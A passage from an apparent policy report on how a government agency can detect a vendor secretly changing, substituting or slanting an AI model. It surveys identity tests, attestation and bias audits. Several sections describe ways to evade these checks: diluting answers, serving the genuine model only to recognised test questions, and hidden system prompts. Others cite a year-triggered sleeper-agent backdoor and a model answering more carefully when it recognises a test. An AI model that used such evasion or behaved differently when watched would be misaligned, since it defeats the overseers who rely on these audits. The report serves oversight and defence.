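| A fixed name | gpt-4.1-2025-04-14 | claude-sonnet-4-6 | gemini-3.8-flash |
| An alias | chat-latest | claude-opus-4-5 | gemini-flash-latest |
| What may still change under a fixed name | Infrastructure settings, "a few times a year" | Request router, safety classifiers, sampling logic | Stable models "usually don't change" |
| Minimum notice before retirement | 6 months for main models, 3 for specialised ones, about 2 weeks for previews | 60 days | None stated for stable models, 2 weeks for previews |

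Anthropic makes the firmest promise, stating in *Model IDs and versioning* that it will not update the weights or configuration behind an existing model name. It also warns that the surrounding infrastructure can change and slightly alter the answers, and tells customers that this is the most likely cause of any unexpected difference. That is probably true, but it would also give a vendor an innocent explanation for a hidden change. In a statement quoted by Willison (2024), Jason Clinton of Anthropic wrote that every copy of Claude loads from the same frozen file and that he could not see "anywhere where drift could happen". The next year, infrastructure bugs degraded Claude's answers without any change to that file.

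On 8 October 2026, Google began routing requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash to Gemini 3.8 Flash. It had released 3.7 Flash only eight weeks earlier as a stable model, the kind it recommends for most finished products. An agency that had pinned the older model would have kept getting answers, but from a model it had never tested. Google's cloud service typically returns an error when a customer requests a retired model, which is more annoying but safer, because someone has to find out what happened.

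A contract that banned every change to a model under a fixed name would also ban welcome repairs. For example, three days after releasing GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna in September 2026, OpenAI fixed a bug in how the models processed images and advised customers who use images to repeat their tests.

How much else an agency can keep fixed depends on what it buys. If it runs its own comment-sorting software and only calls Vendor A's API, it can write the system prompt and control the search itself, but Vendor A can still add instructions, adjust its filters or route liability questions to another model. If the agency buys a finished chatbot, Vendor A also controls the search. In November 2026, for example, OpenAI released healthcare configurations of its models that search a dedicated index of medical sources. OpenAI announced the index, and there are good reasons to have one, but a company that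 runs such an index can add or drop sources without changing the model's name or weights.

OpenAI has offered buyers a partial warning by returning a "system fingerprint" with an answer, a code it describes as identifying the current combination of weights, infrastructure and other settings. OpenAI's *Advanced usage* says that a different code may mean different outputs. But *AI model fingerprints are not unique*, a customer's forum post, reports two different codes from the same older model in four tries. OpenAI also generates the code itself, so relying on a matching code means trusting the company.

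### The same name a year later

Facchini (2026), in *Auditing a Moving Target*, tested whether a model under a fixed name keeps the same biases. Each model played an investor who read a startup pitch and a short profile of the founder, then decided whether to invest and how many euros. The main pitch, for a language-learning tool, never changed. The profiles used 36 names to signal the founder's gender and origin. They also varied the founder's university, which was Harvard, Oxford, Tsinghua or a less prestigious university in one of the same countries. Facchini tested every combination of name and university 25 times, for a total of 5,400 questions per test.

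The tests took place in September 2025, September 2026 and October 2026, and used a total of 248,400 API calls. They covered models from OpenAI, Google, DeepSeek and Mistral, and the 2026 tests added one from Anthropic. Of the four models tested in 2025, only the dated version of GPT-4.1 was still available under the same name a year later.

GPT-4.1 received the same prompts in 2025 and 2026, but its pattern of bias changed. Founders from elite universities still got more money, though their advantage shrank from about €17,000 to €13,000. Founders with French names received more than those with White American names in 2025, but not in 2026. Facchini measured nine such effects. If nothing had changed, differences this large between the two years would be expected only about once in 200 tries.

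The evidence for any single effect is weaker. None of the nine changes was significant on the strictest test, which treats the 36 names as the sample instead of the thousands of answers. Facchini also developed the hypothesis after seeing these results, and the 2025 records don't include the model name that OpenAI's server returned. Random variation seems an unlikely explanation for the whole pattern, because the advantage of elite founders barely changed when Facchini repeated the 2026 test five weeks later. But one repeat isn't enough to show how much the model's answers normally vary.

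OpenAI may have deliberately corrected the model, since eight of the nine effects moved closer to zero. However, five of those eight compare other names with White American ones, so one change in how the model treated White American names could have moved all five. OpenAI may instead have changed its infrastructure or a filter, or replaced the model without saying so. Facchini can't tell from the model's answers which of these happened, and nothing in the study suggests that anyone wanted to favour or disfavour French founders.

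Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 changed even faster. Its preference for elite founders grew from 0.71 to 0.88 standard deviations in five weeks, although Anthropic promises not to change the weights behind that model name. During the October test, the first five rounds of questions took 48 minutes and the remaining twenty took 18, which suggests that the service was running differently for part of the time. It is unknown whether that affected the answers. The preference of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol halved over the same five weeks, but it had already varied about as much within a single test, so Facchini treats that model as unstable.

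The bias also persisted when developers replaced their models. Elite founders had the advantage in all 16 tests on the main pitch, and in 33 of 36 combinations when Facchini tested six models on six pitches. A bias that five competing developers share probably comes from similar training data, and an agency couldn't avoid it by changing vendors.

The bias took a different form in DeepSeek's newer model. The older model funded elite founders 7 percentage points more often than other founders and gave the ones it funded about €30,000 more than other funded founders. The newer model gave them only about €9,000 more but funded them 33 percentage points more often. Someone who measured only the amounts would have reported an improvement. In the liability example, an agency that had learned to look for loaded words such as "targeted" might similarly miss the bias in a new version that used neutral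 wording but left out more of the comments from injured people.

Facchini recommends recording which model answered each request and repeating the audit whenever a provider announces a change. That works for upgrades and retirements, but it would not have prompted anyone to retest GPT-4.1, because OpenAI's documents describe infrastructure changes only in general terms, without dates.

### When the fixed version disappears

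Facchini also read the public terms and documentation of six companies. None of the terms guaranteed a stable model or a notice period, although contracts negotiated with governments may differ. The notice periods appear in documentation that the companies can edit. In both cases where Facchini could compare promised and actual notice, customers got three months instead of six. In one of them, OpenAI announced on 14 October 2026 that it would retire GPT-4.1 on 14 January 2027. OpenAI's policy allows shorter notice for safety or compliance reasons, but Facchini found no stated reason. OpenAI did give six months' notice for GPT-5.

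Staff who use a chatbot may get less notice before a model is removed than those who use an API. In May 2026 OpenAI gave ChatGPT customers 90 days' notice that it would remove o3 and 30 days' notice for GPT-4.5. According to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, Amazon and Google set their own retirement dates for the Claude models they offer, so an agency that buys Claude through either company has to check that company's dates.

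A federal rule can easily take more than a year to write. Anthropic generally promises to keep its current models available for about a year after release, so the agency would probably have to change models at least once before it finished the liability rule. Vendor A could train a slant into the next version and retire the pinned one on schedule, without secretly changing the model offered under the old name. The successor trial in the federal clause would give the agency some time to compare the two versions. The agency could also negotiate to keep the old version until the rule is final, since OpenAI says some customers may be able to pay for dedicated capacity after a model's shutdown date.

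### When the buyer holds the weights

Facchini's argument about expiring audits doesn't apply when the agency relying on the audit runs the model on its own computers, because the agency then decides when the model changes and doesn't depend on the vendor's retirement dates.

The agency can check its copy with a cryptographic hash, a more secure form of the checksum described earlier. It runs the weight file through a public formula such as SHA-256, which turns a file of any size into a 64-character hash. Nobody knows a practical way to make another file with the same hash. The agency records the hash when it tests the model, keeps the record where the model's operators can't edit it, and computes the hash again before each use to confirm that it matches. It should do the same for the system prompt, the software that runs the model and any adapters, since changing any of these can alter the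 answers without changing the hash of the weights.

If the vendor supplies the reference code, a match proves only that the agency received the file the vendor meant to send. A match is more useful if the vendor publishes one code for all its customers, because the agency then knows it hasn't received a special version. Any slant in its copy would also be in everyone else's, where researchers and rivals could find it.

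Running a model this way limits the choice of models and requires expensive hardware. The companies with the most capable closed models rarely give ordinary customers the weights, so a civilian agency would usually have to choose a model that anyone can download and accept some loss of ability. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte, so it would need at least 13 AI chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each just to load.

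The agency would also need engineers to keep the service running, restrict access to it and install security updates. Those updates mostly fix the software around the model, so if researchers found a new way to hide instructions in a public comment, the agency might have to wait for a retrained model and test it from the beginning. A frozen model also lacks information about events after its training. Smaller agencies might share one installation, but whoever ran it could then alter the model for all of them.

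A hash can't reveal whether the weights were biased when the agency received them. For DeepSeek's downloadable models, a matching hash would confirm only that the agency had the same censored model as everyone else. The agency could retrain the model to remove a bias it knew about, but a hidden backdoor might survive the retraining.

Still, freezing a slanted model preserves the evidence. If an engineer at Vendor A came forward three years later, investigators could examine the exact file and run the same comments through it again. Facchini reports that Anthropic has promised to preserve its released models' weights for as long as the company exists. That could allow a similar investigation into a model that no customer holds, though the company would have to cooperate or face a court order. Anthropic could also give the government a hash of the weights on the day it releases a model. The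 hash wouldn't reveal the weights, but investigators could use it later to confirm they had the right file. It wouldn't prove which model had answered the agency's questions, a problem the next section discusses.

### What the published prompts leave out

xAI began publishing Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code, after the "white genocide" replies of May 2025. Neowin (2025) called this a first for a leading AI company. In fact Anthropic had started nine months earlier, as Willison (2024), in *Anthropic Release Notes*, recorded, and had promised to keep its prompts up to date. Other developers were less open. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) found that OpenAI and Google DeepMind disclosed no system prompts for their leading models, and that Meta and DeepSeek disclosed none for the services they ran themselves.

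Anthropic's published prompts are incomplete. Its *System prompts* gives one version of the core prompt for current models, the one used in some chats with web search turned off. Willison found in 2025 that Anthropic had left out the descriptions of the model's tools. These descriptions can include instructions on when to search and how to use the results, so someone could edit them to slant the model's choice of evidence without changing the published prompt. The published prompts also apply only to Anthropic's own apps, not to the API that an agency's software would use.

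xAI publishes templates for several features, including the main chat assistant and search summaries, according to SourcePulse's *grok-prompts*. In a template, software fills in some of the text when a question arrives. A reader can check the fixed wording but can't see everything the model received for a particular question. The unexplained text that Convovo noticed in its Grok API requests is a reminder of how much can remain hidden.

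Nobody seems to have systematically compared the published prompts with the ones in use. The closest thing to a test came in July 2025, when xAI quoted the old instructions it blamed for Grok's antisemitic posts. Willison found that one of them, about not being afraid to offend "people who are politically correct", was missing from the published history. This may have been an accident, because xAI was updating the public copy by hand, but anyone who relied on that copy would have been misled. Willison suggested publishing each prompt automatically when xAI puts it into use.

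Outsiders could give the published prompt to the same version of the model through the API, then compare it with the public chatbot by asking both the same few hundred questions. A consistent difference might mean that the chatbot has an extra instruction, though a filter or a search setting could also cause it.

Even a perfect public record wouldn't be enough for the liability rule, because Vendor A could add a line for one agency only. The agency needs a log of the full text the model received with each request the agency sent, including anything Vendor A added. Vendor A could still falsify the log, but a false log would be strong evidence against the vendor if an employee later revealed the real instructions.

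Publishing a prompt also doesn't reveal what training has put in the model's weights. Vendor A could publish the instruction "present each option fairly" and train its model to treat the safe harbour as the moderate choice and strict liability as the extreme one. The model would then follow the instruction and still favour Vendor A. After xAI removed the prompt line protecting Musk and Trump, Grok's answers stayed soft even though the prompt now looked harmless. An ordinary line in a prompt could even trigger hidden behaviour. The system prompt in Anthropic's apps tells Claude the current date, for good reason, but the year activated the backdoor in the sleeper-agents experiment.

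Even so, publishing prompts makes it riskier to steer a model by editing its prompt, which is the quickest method. Anyone could read the "politically incorrect" line in Grok's published prompt, for example. To steer a model secretly, a vendor with public prompts would have to hide the instruction somewhere else or spend weeks on training.

### Measuring a model against its maker's promises

Some developers also publish long documents about how their models should behave, such as OpenAI's Model Spec, first released in 2024, and Anthropic's constitution, which was mentioned in its dispute with the Pentagon. In the Model Spec, OpenAI tells the model not to steer users towards an agenda of its own, including through selective emphasis or leaving out certain viewpoints. In the constitution it published in January 2026, Anthropic asks Claude to be as candid about Anthropic's conduct and policy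 positions as about anyone else's. Both companies use these documents in training, but their models may still not follow every principle in them.

An agency buying Claude can test it against these documents. For example, it could ask Claude for a memo on strict liability for AI developers and another on the same rule for makers of medical devices. If Claude consistently spent more words on the costs to companies in the AI memo, the agency would have reason to suspect that Claude was breaking Anthropic's own standard. The agency would have to allow for real differences between the industries, perhaps by inventing two industries with identical facts and placing Anthropic in only one of them. However, Claude might recognise such an artificial test and answer more carefully than usual.

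A model can fall short of its maker's principles by accident, so a failed test wouldn't establish covert steering. But Vendor A would have to explain why its model departed from what it had told customers. Without a published standard, it could say that the model's emphasis was a matter of judgement.

The wording leaves much open to dispute, since "selective emphasis" could describe almost any two-page summary of 40,000 comments. A developer can also revise its document at any time, but OpenAI keeps earlier versions of the Model Spec public, so a buyer can at least see when a promise changed and test the model again.

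## Can a buyer check which model is answering?

An agency that uses a model through an API can't inspect the weights, so it has only the vendor's word that a version name still refers to the same model. It can look for evidence by comparing the model's answers with a trusted set of reference answers, a test that researchers have made cheap enough to run every hour. It can also ask the vendor for technical proof of which model produced an answer. These methods can reveal a changed or substituted model, but they can't show that the expected model is impartial.

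Asking the model what it is doesn't work. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) asked several downloadable models this question. They named at most a model family and a developer, and a one-line system prompt saying the model was Meta's Llama generally made other companies' models give that name.

### How many answers does a test need?

Language models answer partly at random, so the agency has to compare many answers. It starts from a null hypothesis, the assumption that each possible answer to a question is as likely now as it was when the reference answers were collected. The agency rejects this assumption if the two sets of answers differ by more than chance would plausibly produce. The test's significance level is how often it gives a false alarm when nothing has changed. Its power is how often it detects a real change of a given size.

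Suppose that in spring Vendor A's model recommended an individual reply to 50% of the comments on the liability rule, and the agency wants to know whether that rate has since moved to 55%. For 5% significance and 80% power, the number of answers it needs from each period is roughly

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two rates, and 7.85 follows from the chosen significance and power. This gives about 1,560 answers in each period. To detect a move to 52%, the agency would need about 9,800.

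A shift of two percentage points would change 200 of 10,000 recommendations, as in the earlier example of a slanted model. The agency would need nearly all its comments to detect steering of that size if it used different comments in each period. It would need far fewer if it gave the model the same comments both times, because differences between the comments would then cancel out. Suppose an unchanged model always gave the same recommendation for the same comment, and the steering pushed every affected recommendation the same way. About 400 comments would then give the agency an 80% chance of detecting the steering. Around eight recommendations would change, and even six changes in the same direction would be unlikely to happen by chance. Real models are less consistent, so the agency would need more than 400 comments.

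Frequent testing also produces false alarms. An agency that tested every week at a 5% significance level would have a 93% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. Using a 0.1% level each week would cut that chance to about 5%, but each test would then need slightly more than twice as many answers.

### Comparing whole answers

Counting recommendations reveals only the changes that the agency thought to count. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, compared whole texts instead, using a measure of distance called maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

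MMD(P, Q) = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(y, y′)] − 2E[k(x, y)]

Here x and x′ are two answers from the reference P, y and y′ are two answers from today's service Q, E means the average, and k is a score for how similar two answers to the same prompt are. The formula adds the average similarity within each set and subtracts twice the average similarity between the sets. If the same model wrote both sets, answers from different sets are as similar as answers from the same set, so the distance is zero.

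If a model answers only yes or no, k can be 1 when two answers match and 0 when they don't. If the reference model says yes half the time, two of its answers match 50% of the time. If today's model says yes 60% of the time, two of its answers match 52% of the time, and one answer from each model matches 50% of the time. The distance is then 0.50 + 0.52 − 2 × 0.50, or 0.02. If today's model says yes 55% of the time, the distance falls to 0.005, which is why detecting small shifts takes so many answers.

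For longer texts, Gao and colleagues counted the positions at which two answers had the same token, or piece of text. To judge the result, they found how large a distance chance alone would produce. One way to do this is to pool the two sets of answers, split them at random many times, and count how often a random split gives a distance at least as large as the real one.

The test used 25 prompts, each a fragment of Wikipedia for the model to continue, and an average of ten answers per prompt. At 5% significance, it had a median power of 77.4% against models that had been quantised (stored at lower precision) or watermarked (made to leave a hidden statistical pattern in their text). It also detected fine-tuning more than half the time after one pass through 1,000 examples, even when the examples were computer code, which is largely unrelated to the Wikipedia prompts. If a vendor retrained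 its model on liability, the model's answers on other subjects might therefore change detectably too.

*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes a test for an auditor who has a copy of the model's weights. For each of 100 ordinary prompts, the auditor collects one answer from the service and 100 from the copy. The auditor then uses the copy to score how predictable the words in each answer are, and notes where the service's answer ranks among the copy's 100. If the service runs the same model, its answer is equally likely to land at any rank, so over many prompts the ranks should spread out evenly. Ranks that bunch together indicate that the models differ.

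Zhu and colleagues averaged the test's power over every mixture of the real model and a substitute, from 0% to 100% substitute. The average was between 0.39 and 0.64 for 4-bit quantised versions of three models, but only about 0.05, no better than chance, for 8-bit versions of two of them. It was at least 0.86 when they added a hidden system prompt telling the model to ignore its safety rules. An instruction to list the safe harbour first would change a model's output far less than such a prompt, which affects how the model talks about nearly everything.

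### Cheaper tests for smaller changes

Some APIs return both the token the model chose and the probabilities of the tokens it considered. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) sent models the letter "x", asked for one token in reply, and recorded the logarithms of the probabilities of the most likely tokens. These numbers vary a little between requests, partly because the server handles other customers' requests at the same time, so the researchers averaged them over several requests before comparing different periods.

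The researchers tried this on 290 altered versions of five small models. The test could detect a single step of fine-tuning, in which the developer adjusts the weights once after one example. Checking a model every hour for a year would cost about $0.14 at GPT-4.1's prices, compared with $146 for the MMD test. The test works because ordinary fine-tuning slightly changes all the weights, including those that affect the reply to "x". Adapters, which only add a small file of weights, change the model much less and were hard to detect with every method the researchers tried.

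Most APIs don't reveal token probabilities. In their 2026 paper on token-efficient detection, Chauvin and colleagues instead searched for prompts at which a model gives two possible first words almost equal probability. With the randomness setting at zero, a model normally begins its answer to a prompt the same way every time, but at these prompts it begins sometimes with one word and sometimes with the other. A tiny change in the weights can make it begin with only one of them. The researchers found such prompts for about three quarters of the 131 live services they searched.

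| Test | What the tester needs | Cost of hourly checks for a year | Live services tested | Services flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMD | Many reference answers | $146 | 31 | 11 |
| Rank test | A copy of the weights | Not reported | 4 | 2 |
| Token probabilities | A service that reveals them | $0.14 | 189, over more than four months | 29 |
| Undecided prompts | Only the first word of each answer | About $2.20 | 53, over 23 days | 8 |

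The first two tests compared services with the original downloadable weights, while the other two looked for changes over time. Gao and colleagues found that some companies' versions of Llama differed more from Meta's original than a different model would have. The token-probability test found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in models whose weights anyone can download. It found none in the 19 OpenAI services tested and one among the 14 from xAI.

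Outsiders could seldom find out what had happened. When Chauvin and colleagues asked four companies about earlier suspected changes, two declined to give details and two, including xAI, didn't reply. But Together AI's public changelog confirmed one of the eight changes found with the undecided prompts, in which the company had redirected requests for an older Mistral model to an entirely different one. Nothing in these results suggests a political motive, and saving money or routine maintenance seems a more likely explanation for most of the changes.

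Resellers are a greater worry for an agency that buys through a small integrator. *AgentProv* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey in which 45.8% of the resold models tested failed an identity check. In one case a reseller had replaced GPT-5 with GLM-4-9B, a much smaller Chinese model. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), which applied the MMD test to three resellers, warns that passing the test covers only the answers sampled and does not certify the service.

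### Honest changes and false alarms

A provider can change a model's text without changing the model, and a detection method may flag the difference. In one of Zhu and colleagues' tests, the MMD method flagged a Mistral model on Hugging Face's service every time while the service was leaving out the space at the start of each answer. Once the researchers restored the space, the method flagged the model only about a fifth of the time.

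System prompts cause more trouble because the tests can mistake them for a change of model. Wang and colleagues tested five models with each of three harmless system prompts, leaving the weights unchanged. The MMD test wrongly reported a different model in 10 of the 15 cases and the rank test in 8. One of the prompts was a single blank space, and even that made the MMD test report a different model for three of the five models.

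In *CertClaim*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026) found the same problem in coding agents, which read, edit and run software for a customer. A provider may reasonably turn extended reasoning on or off, adjust the randomness or add project notes. All six existing tests that the researchers tried wrongly flagged an honest provider under at least one permitted configuration. Collecting more data makes this worse, because the test then detects real but harmless differences more reliably.

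Researchers have tried three ways around this in 2026:

- **Tool choices.** Wang and colleagues ignore the text and record which of several equivalent tools an agent picks, such as one email service over another. Their test distinguished all 630 pairs of different models and gave one false alarm in the 15 system-prompt cases. It takes about 1,000 requests and costs less than a dollar.
- **Permitted configurations.** Lu and colleagues test the model in every configuration the provider may use, and reject its claim only if no single configuration explains all the evidence. The test kept false alarms within its limit in all 18 settings, which included services claiming to run GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5. On average, a substitute looked more suspicious than an honest service 99.2% of the time. The test did worst on blends of the claimed model with a close relative.
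- **Odd answers.** *API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, describes a test that first allows for any shift affecting all the answers, then counts those that would still be very surprising from the claimed model. Its false-alarm rate was at most 6.9% on each of 26 live services that appeared to be honest.

These improvements help a customer who worries about being billed for one model and served a cheaper one. They have a serious drawback for an agency worried about steering, because they avoid false alarms partly by not flagging added system prompts. Vendor A could use such a prompt to slant the liability memo, and a test that overlooked it would correctly report that the model was the same.

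The agency could deal with this by writing its own short list of permitted configurations into the contract. Lu and colleagues' lists allow for common variations because their audits cover services sold to the public. An agency could approve one system prompt and one set of search and filter settings, and count any other configuration as a breach. It would still have to test with questions about AI liability, since a line added to the prompt that applies only to that subject may not change answers about anything else.

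Another clue is the number of input tokens processed, which many APIs report and the customer can compare with its own count. Wang and colleagues made this comparison for 75 services on OpenRouter, a marketplace for model APIs. They found that 44% of the reported counts differed from what the model's official format would produce, in some cases because the provider had added a hidden system prompt. The check takes almost no effort, but it relies on the vendor to report its count accurately.

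### When a changed model passes the test

Every test needs a reference the agency can trust. For a downloadable model, the agency can run the original weights. For a closed model bought through a reseller, it can use the developer's API, as Wang and colleagues did when they confirmed that nine OpenAI models on OpenRouter matched the official versions. But if Vendor A is the developer, there is no independent reference. The agency can only compare today's answers with earlier ones, and if the model was slanted from the start, the earlier answers are slanted too.

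A vendor can also alter only some of the answers instead of replacing the model altogether. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) calls this "dilution". When Cai and colleagues replaced one in five of a large Llama model's answers with answers from an 8-bit version, the MMD test detected the mixture no more often than chance. API-TAIL did better with 200 requests, detecting a 10% mixture at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 combinations of substitute and settings. In one of the other three, where the substitute was a previous release of the same model, it never detected the mixture. A slightly slanted version of Vendor A's model would probably resemble the original at least as closely as that release did.

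A provider that recognises test questions can answer them with the genuine model and use another for everything else. Auditors therefore try to make their questions look like ordinary work. A government agency has an advantage because it can test with its actual work. It could resubmit a few hundred old comments mixed in with new ones, and Vendor A would have trouble telling which comments were the test.

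When a test finds a change, it measures the size of the difference but doesn't show whether the model has moved towards the safe harbour or away from it. A repaired bug can produce a larger MMD distance than a deliberate slant. The agency would have to read the changed answers to see whom they favour, and the next section discusses how an auditor might look for the purpose behind them. Still, an alarm gives the agency a date and a reason to question the vendor, and the agency can stop using the model for the liability rule in the meantime.

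### Proof from hardware and mathematics

If the vendor cooperates, an agency can get evidence about individual answers instead of inferring a change from hundreds of them. The figures in the last column come from small models or from the example below.

| | What it proves | What the agency must trust | Cost and scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attestation | A protected computer loaded a particular set of weights and software | The chipmaker, the servers' physical security and whoever inspected the software | Less than 3% lower output on a busy server, for a model with 8 billion parameters on one chip |
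| Zero-knowledge proof | An answer follows from a given input and a set of weights fixed in advance | The mathematics and the proof software | Several minutes per proof for a model with 13 billion parameters |
| Recomputation | A sample of answers matches what the reference model would produce | Whoever holds the reference copy and picks the sample | Depends on the sample; about 1% of the original computing in the example below |

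For attestation, the vendor runs the model on a secure processor with a signing key that only the manufacturer can certify. As the weights and software load, the processor computes their hashes (the file fingerprints described earlier) and signs them. The agency checks the signature and compares the hashes with those of the version it tested. Since a hash doesn't reveal the weights, this could work even for a closed model.

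Nvidia has built the technology into its Hopper and Blackwell chips. Cai and colleagues tested it on one H100 chip running a small Llama model. Users waited 9% to 16% longer for the first token. The server's total output fell by 15% when it handled one request at a time, but by less than 3% when it handled 64 at once, which is closer to commercial use. The largest models run on many chips together, and the researchers didn't measure the slowdown in that setup.

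A hash means little unless someone has inspected what it refers to, so Cai and colleagues want the software that runs the model to be open source. The protected area also has to include the system prompt, the filters and the search software. If any of these is outside it, Vendor A can change the question before it reaches the attested model. Secure processors also have flaws. In October 2025 academics published TEE.fail, an attack that used equipment costing less than $1,000 to extract attestation keys from servers with recent Intel and AMD processors. The attack requires physical access to the server, which the company running the data centre has but an outside hacker seldom does.

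A vendor can use a zero-knowledge proof to show which model answered, without relying on the chipmaker. The vendor first publishes a commitment, a code that ties it to one set of weights without revealing them. For each answer, it produces a mathematical proof that those weights, applied to that input, give that output. Anyone can check the proof. If the agency requires that the input contain only text it approved, the vendor can't add a hidden instruction.

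Proving which model produced an answer is slow. A 2025 paper by Chauvin and colleagues reports that zkLLM, a system from 2024, takes several minutes per proof for a model with 13 billion parameters, and calls this impractical for a busy service. At five minutes each, proofs for 10,000 comments would take about 35 days on one machine. Later systems may be faster, but the models that agencies want to use are much larger. An agency might reasonably ask for proofs of only the few answers that matter most, such as the final options memo.

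A simpler method is recomputation, in which the vendor records its answers and the random choices behind them, and a checker with a copy of the model reruns a sample. Suppose Vendor A's steering has altered 200 of the 10,000 recommendations. A random sample of 100 would have about an 87% chance of including at least one altered answer, and a sample of 300 would have more than a 99% chance. If the vendor had altered only ten answers, both samples would probably miss them. The checker would use the approved system prompt, so the rerun could reveal either a change in the weights or a hidden instruction that changed an answer.

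The checker can't demand an exact match, though. Cai and colleagues sent 100 prompts to commercial services and to their own copies of two models, with randomness turned off, and the outputs never matched exactly. Different chips and software round numbers differently, and one early difference can change the rest of an answer. A system called TOPLOC has the provider send a compact fingerprint of the model's internal calculations, which the checker compares with its own, allowing for small differences. The checker needs the model's weights to do this, so the developer must still trust someone with them. For a closed model that might be a government laboratory, although people outside the government may not trust it to report a slant that officials like.

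*Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) proposes a less demanding form of cooperation. Many services show a short summary of the model's reasoning beside its answer. Before the service starts, an auditor trains a small add-on for each approved model that makes these summaries use certain words slightly more often. The auditor keeps the words secret and can later count them to check the model's identity. The check covers only the summary, so a provider that generates the summary and answer separately could use the approved model for the summary and another for the answer.

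### A genuine model can still be biased

Suppose Vendor A trained its model from the beginning to favour the safe harbour. Attestation would correctly confirm that the agency was using that model, and a zero-knowledge proof that the model produced the memo would be valid. A checker who reran the request would get the same slanted memo. If the agency then stamped the memo "verified", officials might trust it more than they should.

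Proof of a model's identity is more useful with an audit. Auditors can spend weeks studying one version of a model, but their findings are of little use if the vendor can replace it the next day. With attestation, the agency can show that the model the auditors examined is the one that summarised the comments.

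## Can independent auditors find a hidden political aim?

In a black-box audit, the auditor sends a model questions and studies the answers. In a white-box audit, the auditor also examines the weights or internal workings, and sometimes the training data. Black-box tests have revealed broad political leanings and shown that some models favour their own developer. They have done worse in experiments where researchers planted an aim and trained the model to conceal it. Auditors can do better with more access, but the company being audited usually decides how much they get.

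### Changing one detail

The simplest test of political balance is to make the same request twice with one detail changed. If the detail shouldn't matter but the answers consistently differ, the model is biased. An auditor can swap the party, the country (as the Oversight Board did with its protest flyers) or the company.

For the liability rule, an auditor could describe a hospital patient harmed by an AI system's bad advice and ask Vendor A's model for a memo with three options for who should pay. The auditor would name Vendor A as the system's maker in half the requests and a rival, Vendor B, in the other half, changing nothing else. Suppose the auditor collects 200 memos of each kind, and the safe harbour option comes first in 62% of the memos about Vendor A and 50% of those about Vendor B. Chance alone would produce a gap this large less than 2% of the time.

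Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026), in *Value Leakage*, use a formula that turns such a gap into the share of answers the bias must have changed:

share changed = (p₁ − p₀) / (1 − p₀)

p₁ is the rate for Vendor A and p₀ is the rate for Vendor B, so the share is 0.12 / 0.50, or 24%. The formula divides by 1 − p₀ because half the memos would have put the safe harbour first anyway, so the bias could change only the other half.

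An agency can run this test without Vendor A's help, but the test could easily miss the slant that matters. The rule would bind Vendor A whichever company caused the accident in the memo, so a model trained to prefer the safe harbour would rank it first for both companies, and the auditor would find no difference. The auditor therefore also needs to ask the model for the best case for strict liability and the best case for the safe harbour, then compare their detail and evidence. This result is harder to interpret because one case may be stronger than the other.

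### Even-handedness scores

Anthropic tests its models for political bias by comparing their answers to paired requests from opposing political perspectives. *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes giving six models 1,350 such pairs on 150 topics. The tasks included essays, stories, jokes and evaluations of evidence. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the answers, and a model would lose marks for writing three detailed paragraphs for one side and only bullet points for the other. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%.

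Claude graded the answers in Anthropic's test, so Anthropic checked the results with other graders. GPT-5 agreed with Claude on 92% of the even-handedness judgements in a sample, while human graders in a similar exercise agreed with one another 85% of the time. But according to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 sometimes accepted a pair of answers when one was polite but avoided the request, and Claude did not. The two models disagreed most over Llama 4, so its low score depends partly on which model graded it.

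Claude, Grok and Llama also ran with their makers' system prompts, while GPT-5 and Gemini ran with none. Anthropic had recently added instructions on political balance to Claude's prompt. An agency that uses Claude through the API doesn't get that prompt, so its results could be worse than the published score.

Anthropic's scores have since risen. Earlier in 2026 it reported 95% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 96% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. In October it reported 99% for three newer models, according to The Stochastic Parrot's *Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It* (2026). The site, a largely automated news outlet, found no statement of how many prompt pairs Anthropic had used, which model had graded them or what the margin of error was.

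The site also ran its own test of 36 pairs, with graders from outside Anthropic. Alibaba's Qwen rated Claude Sonnet 5.5 even-handed on all 36 pairs and Claude Haiku 5.5 on 34, while Gemini rated each model even-handed on 35. With so few pairs, the true rates could be between 82% and 100%, so the test is weak support for Anthropic's figure. The site found stronger signs of bias in OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, which refused the Republican version of one request in 7 of 10 tries and the Democratic version in 1 of 10.

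Even if a score of 99% is accurate, the model could still have a serious slant on one subject. The 2025 test averaged nine pairs per topic. A model that failed all nine pairs on one topic and passed every other pair would score 99.3%.

OpenAI has a similar test of about 500 questions on 100 topics and also uses one of its own models to grade the answers. Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* (2025) reports OpenAI's claim that GPT-5 showed less political bias than the company's earlier models. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) calls the company a leader in such evaluations but gives no scores.

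Outsiders who measured bias differently got less favorable results. In June 2026 the Washington Post found that GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments in 80% of cases, while Gemini 3.1 Pro gave both sides in 93%, according to The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*. Grok also leaned left more often than not, although an earlier version had scored 96% on Anthropic's test. These results don't necessarily conflict, because a model can write equally good essays for either side on request and still give one side's arguments when nobody specifies a side. The second behavior matters more to an agency, because officials usually ask for a summary of the arguments rather than a case for one side.

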